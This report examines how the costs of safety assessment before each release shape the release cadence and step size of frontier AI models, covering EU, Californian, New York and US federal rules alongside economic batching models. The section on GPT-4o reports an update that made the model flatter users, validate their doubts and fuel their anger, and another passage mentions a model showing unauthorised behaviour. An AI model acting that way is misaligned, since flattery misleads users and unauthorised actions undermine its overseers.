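# How per-release assessment costs affect AI release cadence and iterative deployment

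## What counts as a release, and why developers deploy in steps

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic change their AI models many times a year. Some laws and company policies require a safety assessment before a new model, or a material change to an existing one, reaches the public. The per-release cost is the money, staff time and delay that this assessment adds for each additional release.

Suppose a developer has a small improvement ready, such as a model that makes fewer mistakes in spreadsheets, and a much larger release is three months away. The developer can assess and ship the improvement now, or hold it and assess both together later. If most of the assessment work is the same for a small change as for a large one, waiting looks like less work overall. A developer that often waits will release less often, and each release will be a bigger jump from the last. That would be an odd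 result for a safety rule, because a common argument for how AI companies deploy is that small steps are safer than big ones.

Developers can hold models back for reasons other than cost. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar": the model had become more persistent at its tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, and Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, gave its predecessor as GPT-6 Astra, so public releases skipped a version for safety reasons. Release dates alone therefore don't show why there was a gap between releases.

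### Five kinds of change

A release makes a new or changed model available to people outside the developer. An update is a change to a product already on the market. Companies use their models internally before releasing them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Of these, only external deployment is a release.

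Developers build a language model in two stages. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains, pretraining produces a raw model of text, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to write code, solve science problems and act as an assistant. A developer can redo either stage, or leave the model alone and change what surrounds it. Dated examples of each kind of change appear in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*:

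- A new model. GPT-5.6 Sol began its rollout on 9 July 2026 as the flagship for complex work.
- Further training of an existing model. In October 2025 OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of distress more accurately.
- A changed system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation. In January 2026 OpenAI used one to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.
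- A new tool, or the loss of one. Tools let a model search the web, analyse files or run code. In May 2026 OpenAI took canvas, a feature for writing and coding, out of two GPT-5.5 models.
- Wider access. Developers could use GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and paying ChatGPT users got it on 14 May.

Product names don't reliably show which of these has happened. OpenAI launched o3-pro as a separate product in June 2025, but it was the existing o3 model set to run longer before answering, and OpenAI referred readers to the safety document for o3.

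How much users notice a change doesn't depend only on whether the model was retrained. They notice a new model because it comes with a new name and an announcement. Only the people who gain access notice when a developer widens it, and removing a tool annoys those who relied on it. A new system prompt can change the tone of every conversation without any retraining, while further training can go unnoticed or cause an uproar.

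In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, caused an uproar. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company expected a fairly subtle change and did not announce it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Staff changed the system prompt late that night to soften the effect, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million at the time. One lesson OpenAI drew was that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

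Whether a change counts as an update or a new release matters mainly when a rule requires an assessment for each release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on risks of severe harm, bases the distinction mainly on capability. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, as well as significant changes in how people can use an existing model (such as letting them fine-tune it) if those changes make the earlier safety reports out of date. It covers incremental updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides doubtful cases. The EU's Code of Practice and California's frontier AI law have their own requirements, and OpenAI (2026) matches its practices to them in a separate framework.

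Wherever the line is drawn, it will misclassify some changes. Under OpenAI's wording, the April update to GPT-4o would ordinarily fall below it, since the update altered the model's manner more than its abilities. A line low enough to include that update might also include the system-prompt fix made that Sunday night, which would be much less useful if it had to wait for a full assessment. The line also gives developers an incentive to hold a change that falls just above it for a later release, or to trim the change until it falls just below.

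### Fixed cost, cost that grows with the change, and waiting time

Understanding how the cost of safety testing affects release cadence, meaning how often a developer releases, requires breaking that cost into parts, though people often speak of it as one sum.

Fixed cost is the part of the per-release cost that does not depend on the size of the change. Under the Preparedness Framework, every covered model goes through automated tests, and the Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on the results. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes evaluations for two levels of biological capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, followed by safeguards and threat modelling. If the spreadsheet improvement counted as a covered model, it would go through much the same assessment.

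Other costs grow with the size of the change. When automated tests leave doubt, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or studies in a biology laboratory. A model that crosses a capability threshold also needs new safeguards. Astra was the first model that OpenAI judged to have reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes the stronger protections this required.

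Batching means holding finished changes back so that several go out in one release. It reduces only the fixed part of assessment costs. Let *F* be the fixed cost of each release, and let *n* finished improvements have size-dependent costs that add up to *V*. Shipping them one at a time costs *nF* + *V*, and shipping them together costs *F* + *V*. Batching therefore saves (*n* − 1)*F*, which doesn't depend on *V*.

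This assumes that the size-dependent costs add up, and they may not. The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI concluded that together they may have caused the model to flatter users. If changes interact, a bundle is harder to assess than its parts, and some of the saving disappears. The same account shows that developers batch changes even when no law requires it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, often combining many small adjustments that staff had tested separately. The company described this as its ordinary way of working and gave no reason for it.

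Waiting time is the delay between the moment a model is ready and the moment people can use it. During that delay, the developer may lose revenue or some of its lead over competitors. The wait can be the same for every release or longer for big ones, and whether it encourages developers to bundle changes depends on whether assessments can overlap. If every change must wait six weeks but any number can wait at once, a developer gains nothing by bundling them, because the bundle also waits six weeks and the changes finished first are held until the rest are ready. If only one assessment can run at a time, a queue forms, and bundling becomes the obvious way to clear it.

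Not all safety spending is a per-release assessment cost. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists rebuilt research environments, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, and monitoring that takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Later models also benefit from the rebuilt environments. The pause delayed training and was not a wait for approval of a finished model. Monitoring costs rise with use, regardless of the number of releases. Almost none of this spending would change the choice about the spreadsheet improvement.

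Developers can also lower the fixed cost of each release. One reason OpenAI gave for revising its framework in 2025 was that it was releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep up. It expected to reuse many safeguards, so most deployments would need few new ones.

### The case for small steps

Iterative deployment means releasing successive systems in steps, so that developers and society learn from each before the next. OpenAI argued for the practice in early 2025 in a post titled *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company used to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do all cognitive tasks as well as a person, as a single moment when toy systems would turn into world-changing ones. The post instead describes AGI as one point in a series of ever more useful systems, and on that view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".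 Real use exposes threats and misuse that laboratory work does not, society gets time to adapt, and developers learn from each system how to make the next one safer.

Developers can learn from use without releasing a model to the public, but society cannot adapt to a model that only the developer's staff have seen. In July 2026 OpenAI described failures that its tests had missed and that limited use by its own staff had revealed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) presents this as support for iterative deployment, although no release had taken place.

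Lessons carry over from one system to the next only if the two are enough alike, so it matters how much a release differs from the one before it in capability or behaviour (its step size). OpenAI acknowledged this limit when it called insights from earlier models or other training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones. In an interview for *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, and that some of OpenAI's systems might differ too much from earlier ones for that. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, raised the more basic objection that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities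 before anyone has dealt with them.

A small step that goes wrong is easy to undo. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model within a week of deploying it. OpenAI said it had aimed to improve the length of responses, but automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags.

### GPT-2 and the argument over it

OpenAI made an early attempt at releasing a model in small steps with GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. Worried about misuse, the company first released only a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) treats this as a standard example of staged release, in which developers use the time between stages to research harms and watch for abuse. *On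 the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as allowing more time for testing and for society to adjust.

Staged release is the reverse of batching. OpenAI had the largest model early on but split one big step into four releases. Between releases, partners at four research organisations studied disinformation, extremist misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text. In August OpenAI wrote that their findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plans for the last release. By November it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", though one partner had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

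OpenAI became more inclined to release the largest version of GPT-2 partly because its text was only slightly more credible than that of the version before. Researchers at Cornell University had people rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. Each had about twice as many parameters as the one before, but the gain in credibility fell from 0.65 to 0.19. If OpenAI had gone straight from the smallest version to the largest, it could not have made that comparison with a model already in use. But if a rule had required a full assessment for each release, releasing in steps would have meant paying for four assessments instead of one.

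OpenAI's 2025 post instead presented GPT-2 as a product of its old belief in a sudden leap, which had led it to treat systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who worked on the release, publicly objected. Nolan reported that Brundage called the GPT-2 launch "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each stage. Brundage wrote that none of it rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. He feared that the new account would put the burden of proof on anyone who urged caution.

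The 2019 posts support Brundage's account of how the release went, since they describe findings from one model size informing the decision on the next. It is harder to tell whether the caution was excessive, because nine months without strong evidence of misuse is consistent both with slight danger and with precautions that worked.

### From fixed costs to less safety

The worry about per-release assessment rests on three claims: that fixed costs lead developers to batch changes into fewer releases, that batching makes each step larger, and that larger steps make deployment less safe. Any one of these claims can be false even if the other two are true.

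Fixed assessment costs may not lead developers to batch changes. The costs may be small compared with what a developer earns by shipping a month sooner, or automated tests may keep them low. A rule may also exempt small changes, so that an improvement in spreadsheet work, for example, can ship immediately.

Batching changes into fewer releases may not make steps larger. The average step must grow if progress continues at the same pace, but assessment may slow progress by taking staff and computing power away from research. A developer may also drop minor changes instead of saving them for a later release. It can still release a large step in stages, opening a model to a few trusted users before everyone else.

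The claim that larger steps are less safe is the least certain of the three. A developer that releases twice a year may test each model more thoroughly than one that releases every month, and it may learn much of what it needs from its own staff using the model. Some harms have little to do with how far a model has advanced. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, came from an update that OpenAI had expected few people to notice.

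## What AI rules require before each release, and what it costs

Government rules differ widely in how closely they tie safety assessments to releases, and the European Union's tie them most closely. The EU's AI Act puts one set of duties on the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and another on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. California mainly requires a published report, and New York will require much the same from January 2027. The US federal government has a voluntary review of up to 30 days.

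### The full assessment under the EU Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers the most advanced models. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's obligations by other means. Those obligations have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement and 2 August 2027 as the deadline for models released before the rules began.

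The Safety and Security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Before releasing such a model, a developer writes a framework explaining how it will test its models and how much risk it will accept. The developer writes the framework once, then reviews it yearly and revises it occasionally.

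Each new model needs a full assessment before it goes on the EU market. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, divides this into four steps. First, the developer identifies the risks, which must always include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large numbers of people. Second, it analyses each risk by testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. Third, it decides whether the risks are acceptable by the criteria in its framework. Fourth, if they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again.

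A full assessment of the spreadsheet improvement would have to cover all four risks, just as it would for a new flagship. The Code reduces this work by letting developers reuse any part of a model's earlier assessments that is "still appropriate". A biology test from three months ago might well still be valid if the model has only improved at spreadsheets. But the developer must be able to justify that judgement, and after the GPT-4o episode it isn't obvious that anyone can predict which behaviours a round of training will leave unchanged.

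Most of the waiting time comes from the tests. Evaluation teams need time to design or adapt a test, debug it, run it and analyse the results. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" (about four weeks) as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods, not as a legal minimum. It ties the time to how new the method is, so a team repeating a familiar test may need less. Under the Code, budgets should also allow tests to run in parallel, so testing for four risks needn't take four times as long as testing for one.

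Developers may have more trouble finding qualified evaluators than finding time for the assessment. The Code gives a relevant PhD or three years of work in the field as examples of suitable qualifications. Developers must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model qualifies for an exemption or an early search finds nobody suitable. The Code's example of such a search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A developer that starts looking only when the model is finished could add a month to its wait, which a standing contract with an evaluator would avoid.

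The developer decides for itself whether to release a model, without waiting for approval. By the time of release, it sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. One Model Report can cover several models if the assessment of one makes no sense without the others, which makes it slightly cheaper to release a family of related models together.

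### Changes to a model already on the market

A developer must complete a new full assessment before shipping a deliberate change if it has reasonable grounds to believe the change will materially undermine its earlier case for accepting the risks. According to Samwald and colleagues, further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer can do this. Most small improvements presumably won't meet this threshold.

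Unlike OpenAI's own policy, the Code also covers "propensities", meaning how a model tends to behave. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users could therefore in principle have needed a new assessment, but it might not have, because a developer can only act beforehand on what it expects. If the developer discovers a problem later, the Code allows it "a reasonable amount of time" to update the report.

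Developers have some control over which later changes require a new assessment, because they write the justification themselves. The Model Report must describe the safety margins behind that justification, the conditions under which it would no longer hold, and the developer's plans for the model over the next six months. A developer whose tests show a wide safety margin can make several improvements without reassessing the model, whereas one that barely meets its own limits may have to reassess after nearly every change. The Code therefore gives developers a reason to do more work at major releases so that they can do less at minor ones. They can still ship small changes as soon as they are ready instead of batching them.

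Even without a new release, a developer must send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market, based on the full assessment process. The developer can skip the update if it will release a more capable model in less than a month. For a model released on 1 January, the update is due by 1 July. If the successor comes out on 20 July, the developer needs to assess only the successor, but if it comes out in September, the developer must assess both. This rule mildly discourages long gaps between releases and hardly affects a company that releases a new flagship every few months.

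The six-monthly update can also encourage developers to batch changes. A developer that must do a full assessment around 1 July anyway may hold a change that is ready in May, so that one assessment covers both the change and the update. The wait is at most six months, which puts some limit on how much can change in one release.

Another exemption applies when the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what its tools and settings let it do) have not changed since the last report. A literal reading penalises small updates, because a developer that ships a few harmless tweaks loses the exemption and must produce a full update at six months. The AI Office may well read the clause more generously.

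### Lighter duties for "similarly safe" models

The Code has a cheaper route for models that are no more dangerous than one the developer has already assessed. The developer must compare the new model with a "safe reference model", which must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have gone through the full process with acceptable results. The developer must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if the developer built it.

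A new model counts as similarly safe or safer, for a given risk, if it meets three conditions. First, the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur. Second, the new model scores no higher than the reference model on up-to-date lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. Third, the developer knows of no other difference that would raise the risk, such as weaker safeguards.

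Developers of a model that qualifies don't need to use external evaluators or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every risk, they can also skip the six-monthly updates. They still have to justify the comparison. The route suits a smaller and cheaper version of an existing model, or one with better safeguards. The spreadsheet improvement might fit too, because the route allows minor gains. It helps little with a release that advances the frontier, because such a release usually aims for higher scores.

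The Code's definition of a reference model seems to prevent developers from avoiding full assessments indefinitely by taking small steps and comparing each model only with the one before it. A model released after July 2025 can serve as a reference only once it has completed the full process, so a model that took the lighter route would not ordinarily qualify. Gains therefore add up against the last fully assessed model, and the developer eventually has to pay for another full assessment. Until then, the Code keeps the cost of assessing small steps low, which is probably its most important feature for batching.

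What counts as a release is less clear. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank analysis that drew on support and input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, points out that developers often test unfinished models on real people by putting the models on public comparison sites, showing them to a random share of users or offering private previews to selected customers. The Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions". High-risk systems have a regulated route for such tests, but general-purpose models seem to have none.

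If a preview counts as placing a model on the market, the developer must finish a full assessment before showing the model to even a small group, which leaves little reason to open access gradually. Otherwise, the developer can learn from a few hundred users first and assess the model before everyone else gets it. CERRE warns that a strict reading would burden ordinary testing and a loose one could undermine the Act.

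### High-risk systems and changes planned in advance

The Act's rules for high-risk systems are separate from the Code and apply to a product with a particular purpose, such as screening job applicants, rather than to the general-purpose model inside it. Before selling the product, its provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that the product meets the legal requirements. Providers do this themselves for most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list. Outside assessment bodies are involved in assessing some biometric systems and products such as medical devices, which follow their own sector's procedures.

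The EU AI Act's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications under Article 43(4).

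CERRE applies the definition to a retailer that uses AI to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using the system to decide on internal promotions and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos, it has probably made a substantial modification, which would also make it the provider of the modified system, with a provider's duties. Retraining on the last twelve months of applications is harder to classify, because the system's accuracy may shift between demographic groups. It is also harder to classify an upgrade where the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. Much depends on whether the first assessment anticipated the change.

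The last case matters for release cadence because a single release by OpenAI or Google could raise the same question for every vendor that builds high-risk products on its models. A vendor that hadn't planned for the model swap might skip two versions and upgrade at the third. Its customers would then get one large change, even though the model developer had released a series of small ones.

A provider may not have to repeat the whole assessment after a substantial modification. Under general EU guidance on product rules, which CERRE applies to AI, providers need not repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect. The cost of a new assessment would then depend partly on the size of the change. But it is still unclear which changes count as substantial, and the Commission was still preparing guidelines on this in June 2026. A provider that can't tell whether a change is substantial may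 prefer to wait and settle the question once for several changes.

A broad first assessment makes later updates cheaper, but those updates can still cause harm. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses a system that scores patients' risk before surgery. Its provider recalibrates the system under a plan declared in advance, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. Two other systems in the hospital, which advise on anaesthetics and watch for deterioration after surgery, take those scores as an input. The new scores may fall outside the range that the makers of these two systems tested. The deterioration alarms may then become less reliable, even though nobody has made a substantial modification to any single system.

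The high-risk rules do not apply yet, because the European Union postponed them in summer 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's list, such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. (An older FAQ from the European Commission gives August 2026 and August 2027.) Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Providers therefore have a good reason to release all they can before that date and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

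### California, New York and the federal review

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, a term the law doesn't define. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report, say how far outside evaluators were involved, and follow a safety framework that they write themselves. The law doesn't require particular tests or a waiting period before release.

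SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Many leading models may fall below SB 53's threshold. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If Anthropic counts operations as the law does, SB 53 required no transparency report for those releases and added no per-release cost. A developer that has trained even one model above the threshold still has the law's general duties, such as keeping a framework if the developer is large enough.

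The law counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes together with that used for the original training. Splitting a big training run into several small updates therefore doesn't keep a model below the threshold, and a modest update can push it over. But because the threshold measures computing power rather than capability, a developer can make a much more capable model and stay below it as training becomes more efficient. To address some of this, the law requires a state department to recommend changes to the definition each year, starting in 2027.

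New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. It also treats modified models as SB 53 does, and neither law has a waiting period. The clearest difference is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. The cost of reporting depends on what goes wrong, not on how often a developer releases. New York's law should therefore add little to the cost of each release for a company that already complies in California.

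The federal review is the only one of the three US schemes with a waiting period. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing an earlier ceremony over worries about America's technological lead. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reported that the final text cut the earlier draft's 90-day window to 30 days.

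Under President Trump's AI cybersecurity order, a model becomes a "covered frontier model" if it scores above a threshold on classified benchmarks of cyberattack and cyberdefence skill, which the National Security Agency administers, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

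The thirty-day limit applies only to the first stage. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) points out that ordinary users can wait longer, because public release usually comes after the trusted partners have had the model for a while. Some of this time may not add to the total delay, since a developer could run its EU evaluations during the same month.

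It is unclear how the review treats modified models, including whether each update to a covered model needs another 30 days. A threshold based on tested skill could cover a retrained model as easily as a new one. Federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to design the framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. It is also doubtful how voluntary the review is. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks, and an October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

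### What the duties cost

The best-known cost figures are for high-risk systems. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth about €170,000, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The estimates drew on a study for the Commission led by the think tank CEPS (Renda et al.), which also put the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

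The verification cost, roughly 2% to 4% of the system's value, is the closest of these to the fixed cost of one more release. Setting up the management system costs at least 25 times as much, but a company pays for that only once. The setup cost might keep a small firm out of the market, but it gives a firm already in the market no reason to hold back an update.

Developers can also use some of the set-up work for several laws at once. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has drafted a template for developers' safety frameworks. The template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on sources that include SB 53, so one document can cover much of what both require.

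The 2021 figures are forecasts for modest products, made before the Act passed. They leave out sales lost during a delay and are not a sound basis for estimating the cost for a frontier model. There appears to be no public figure for the cost of one full assessment of a frontier model. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long safety reports with their models but don't give the cost of the work behind them. Neither the Code nor SB 53 charges a fee for each release, so fees are not the main expense. They arise mainly under the high-risk rules, when an outside body does the assessment.

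A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the cost of evaluators might compare with the cost of delay. Suppose ten evaluators work for 20 business days at $1,000 per person per day. That costs $200,000, before computing power and external evaluators. Suppose also that the improvement they are testing would raise a company's $10 billion annual sales by 1%. A four-week delay then costs nearly $8 million in sales, almost 40 times as much as the evaluators. The delay would still cost more than the evaluators if either figure were wrong by a factor of ten.

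With these numbers, holding the improvement for three months to batch it with other changes in one assessment would save the developer $200,000 and lose it about $25 million in sales. But if the developer has made its model slightly less prone to flattery, and no customer will pay more for that, waiting still saves $200,000 and loses no sales. Assessment costs would therefore delay the less profitable improvements, some of which matter for safety.

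Delay may also be a better measure of the burden of assessment than money. If only a handful of people can run the weapons and cyber tests, each assessment takes them away from another, so testing a small release delays a big one.

The table groups the recurring duties by what determines their cost. It leaves out one-off set-up. The federal review appears as a fixed cost because its 30-day limit doesn't depend on the size of the change.

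| Duty | Rule | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the four compulsory risks | EU Code | Fixed |
| Run the standard evaluations, often over about 20 business days | EU Code | Fixed, less any earlier results the developer can reuse |
| Engage external evaluators | EU Code | Fixed; none for similarly safe models |
| Write or update the Model Report at a release | EU Code | Fixed |
| Investigate new risks and add safeguards | EU Code | Grows with the change |
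| Update the Model Report every six months | EU Code | Calendar, with exemptions |
| Review the framework every 12 months | EU Code | Calendar |
| Open a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification | AI Act, Article 43(4) | Fixed; none for changes planned in advance |
| Retest the parts that the modification affects | AI Act, Article 43(4) | Grows with the change |
| Publish a transparency report | SB 53; RAISE Act from 2027 | Fixed; none below 10^26 operations |
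| Review the safety framework every year | SB 53; RAISE Act from 2027 | Calendar |
| Give the government access for up to 30 days | June 2026 order | Fixed, if the developer takes part |

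## Economic models of when fixed costs lead to batching

Harris (1913), in *How Many Parts to Make at Once*, considered a factory that has to set up its machines again for each lot of parts. Bigger lots spread the fixed set-up cost over more parts, but they tie up more money in stock. Harris worked out the lot size that minimizes the total cost. Erlenkotter (2013), in *Ford Whitman Harris's Economical Lot Size Model*, traces the history of this formula, now usually called the economic order quantity.

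For an AI developer, the assessment is the set-up, and finished but unreleased improvements are the stock.

### How long to wait between releases

Suppose a developer finishes improvements at a steady rate of *g* units a month and releases all finished units every *T* months. Holding back one unit costs the developer *h* dollars a month in lost sales. Each release costs *K* dollars to assess, whatever its size.

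Assessment then costs *K*/*T* a month on average. The stock of unreleased improvements is zero just after a release and *gT* just before the next one, so it averages *gT*/2 and costs *hgT*/2 a month. The total monthly cost is

*C* = *K*/*T* + *hgT*/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative, −*K*/*T*² + *hg*/2, to zero gives the best interval:

*T* = √(2*K*/(*hg*)).

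The table's figures are invented for illustration. One unit is the progress the developer in the starting case makes in a month.

| Case | *K* | *g* | *h* | Best interval | Step size | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $2 million | 1 | $4 million | 1 month | 1 unit | $4 million |
| Assessment costs four times as much | $8 million | 1 | $4 million | 2 months | 2 units | $8 million |
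| Improvements are worth ten times as much | $2 million | 1 | $40 million | about 10 days | 0.3 units | $12.6 million |
| Progress is ten times as fast | $2 million | 10 | $4 million | about 10 days | 3.2 units | $12.6 million |

The interval grows with the square root of the assessment cost, so the cost must quadruple for the interval to double. The last two cases have the same interval because *hg* is $40 million in both, but their steps differ by a factor of ten. The step size is *gT* = √(2*Kg*/*h*), so faster progress shortens the interval and enlarges the step. A company could therefore release more often every year while each release became a bigger jump, and the growing jumps wouldn't be visible from release dates alone.

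Missing the best release interval slightly adds little cost. In the starting case, releasing every two months or twice a month costs a developer $5 million a month, compared with $4 million at the best interval. The developer can therefore time a release for a conference, or for the week after a rival's launch, fairly cheaply. Even if the theory is right, real release dates should follow assessment costs only loosely.

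The test for a single change is simpler. The change is worth shipping alone if waiting for the next release would cost more than *K*. Suppose the spreadsheet improvement is worth $500,000 a month and the next big release is three months away. Waiting costs $1.5 million, which is less than a $2 million assessment, so the developer waits. If the improvement were worth $1 million a month, waiting would cost $3 million, and the developer would ship it now.

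The developer counts only its own losses in *h*. If a delay costs users and the developer together four times what it costs the developer alone, the developer waits twice as long as would be best for everyone. A safety fix that brings in no sales has an *h* close to zero, so it waits for the next release however long that takes. (For an improvement that is also dangerous, the public might prefer a longer wait than the developer does.)

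Cheaper assessment works in the other direction. Erlenkotter notes that methods for reducing set-up costs lead to smaller lots.

### Waiting until the gap is large enough

AI progress isn't as steady as the formula assumes. If it comes in bursts, a developer does better to release once the gap between its best model and its public one is large enough. Economists have mostly studied this kind of rule in shop pricing. Changing a price takes staff time and new labels, so a shop may leave a slightly wrong price alone. Economists call these costs "menu costs", after the new menus a restaurant needs when it changes its prices.

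Barro (1972), in *A Theory of Monopolistic Price Adjustment*, showed that a firm that pays a fixed cost to change its price should keep that price until it differs from the best price by a certain amount. Sheshinski and Weiss (1977), in *Inflation and Costs of Price Adjustment*, added steady inflation. Their firm lets inflation erode its real price to a floor, then raises it to a ceiling in one jump. Higher inflation widens the gap between floor and ceiling, so price changes get bigger, much as faster progress makes releases larger.

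A shop loses almost nothing from a slightly wrong price, whereas in the order-quantity model every unit held back costs the same. This difference matters for AI because users may behave more like shoppers, since few will leave over a small gap in quality. If the developer's loss grows with the square of the gap, the best interval between releases grows with the cube root of the assessment cost *K*, so *K* has to rise eightfold for the interval to double. Progress that is ten times as fast then makes releases about 4.6 times as frequent and 2.2 times as large.

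Prices in Argentina followed this pattern quite closely. Alvarez, Beraja, Gonzalez-Rozada and colleagues (2019), in *From Hyperinflation to Stable Prices*, studied 1988 to 1997, when annual inflation ranged from almost 5,000% to below zero. At high inflation, the frequency of price changes rose with roughly the two-thirds power of inflation, so ten times the inflation meant about 4.6 times as many price changes, each about twice as large. At low inflation, neither the frequency nor the size changed much with inflation, presumably because shops were mostly responding to their own costs and demand.

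The closest parallel to a safety rule comes from American supermarkets. In *The Magnitude of Menu Costs*, Levy, Bergen, Dutta and colleagues (1997) measured what five chains spent on changing prices. One chain operated under laws that required a separate price tag on every item, and each price change cost it about two and a half times as much as it cost the others. The others changed prices two and a half times as often. That chain may have differed from the others in other ways, but it also changed the prices of products exempt from the laws over three times as often as the prices of products the laws covered. So a legal requirement that raised the cost of each change made changes rarer, and by more than a square-root rule would predict.

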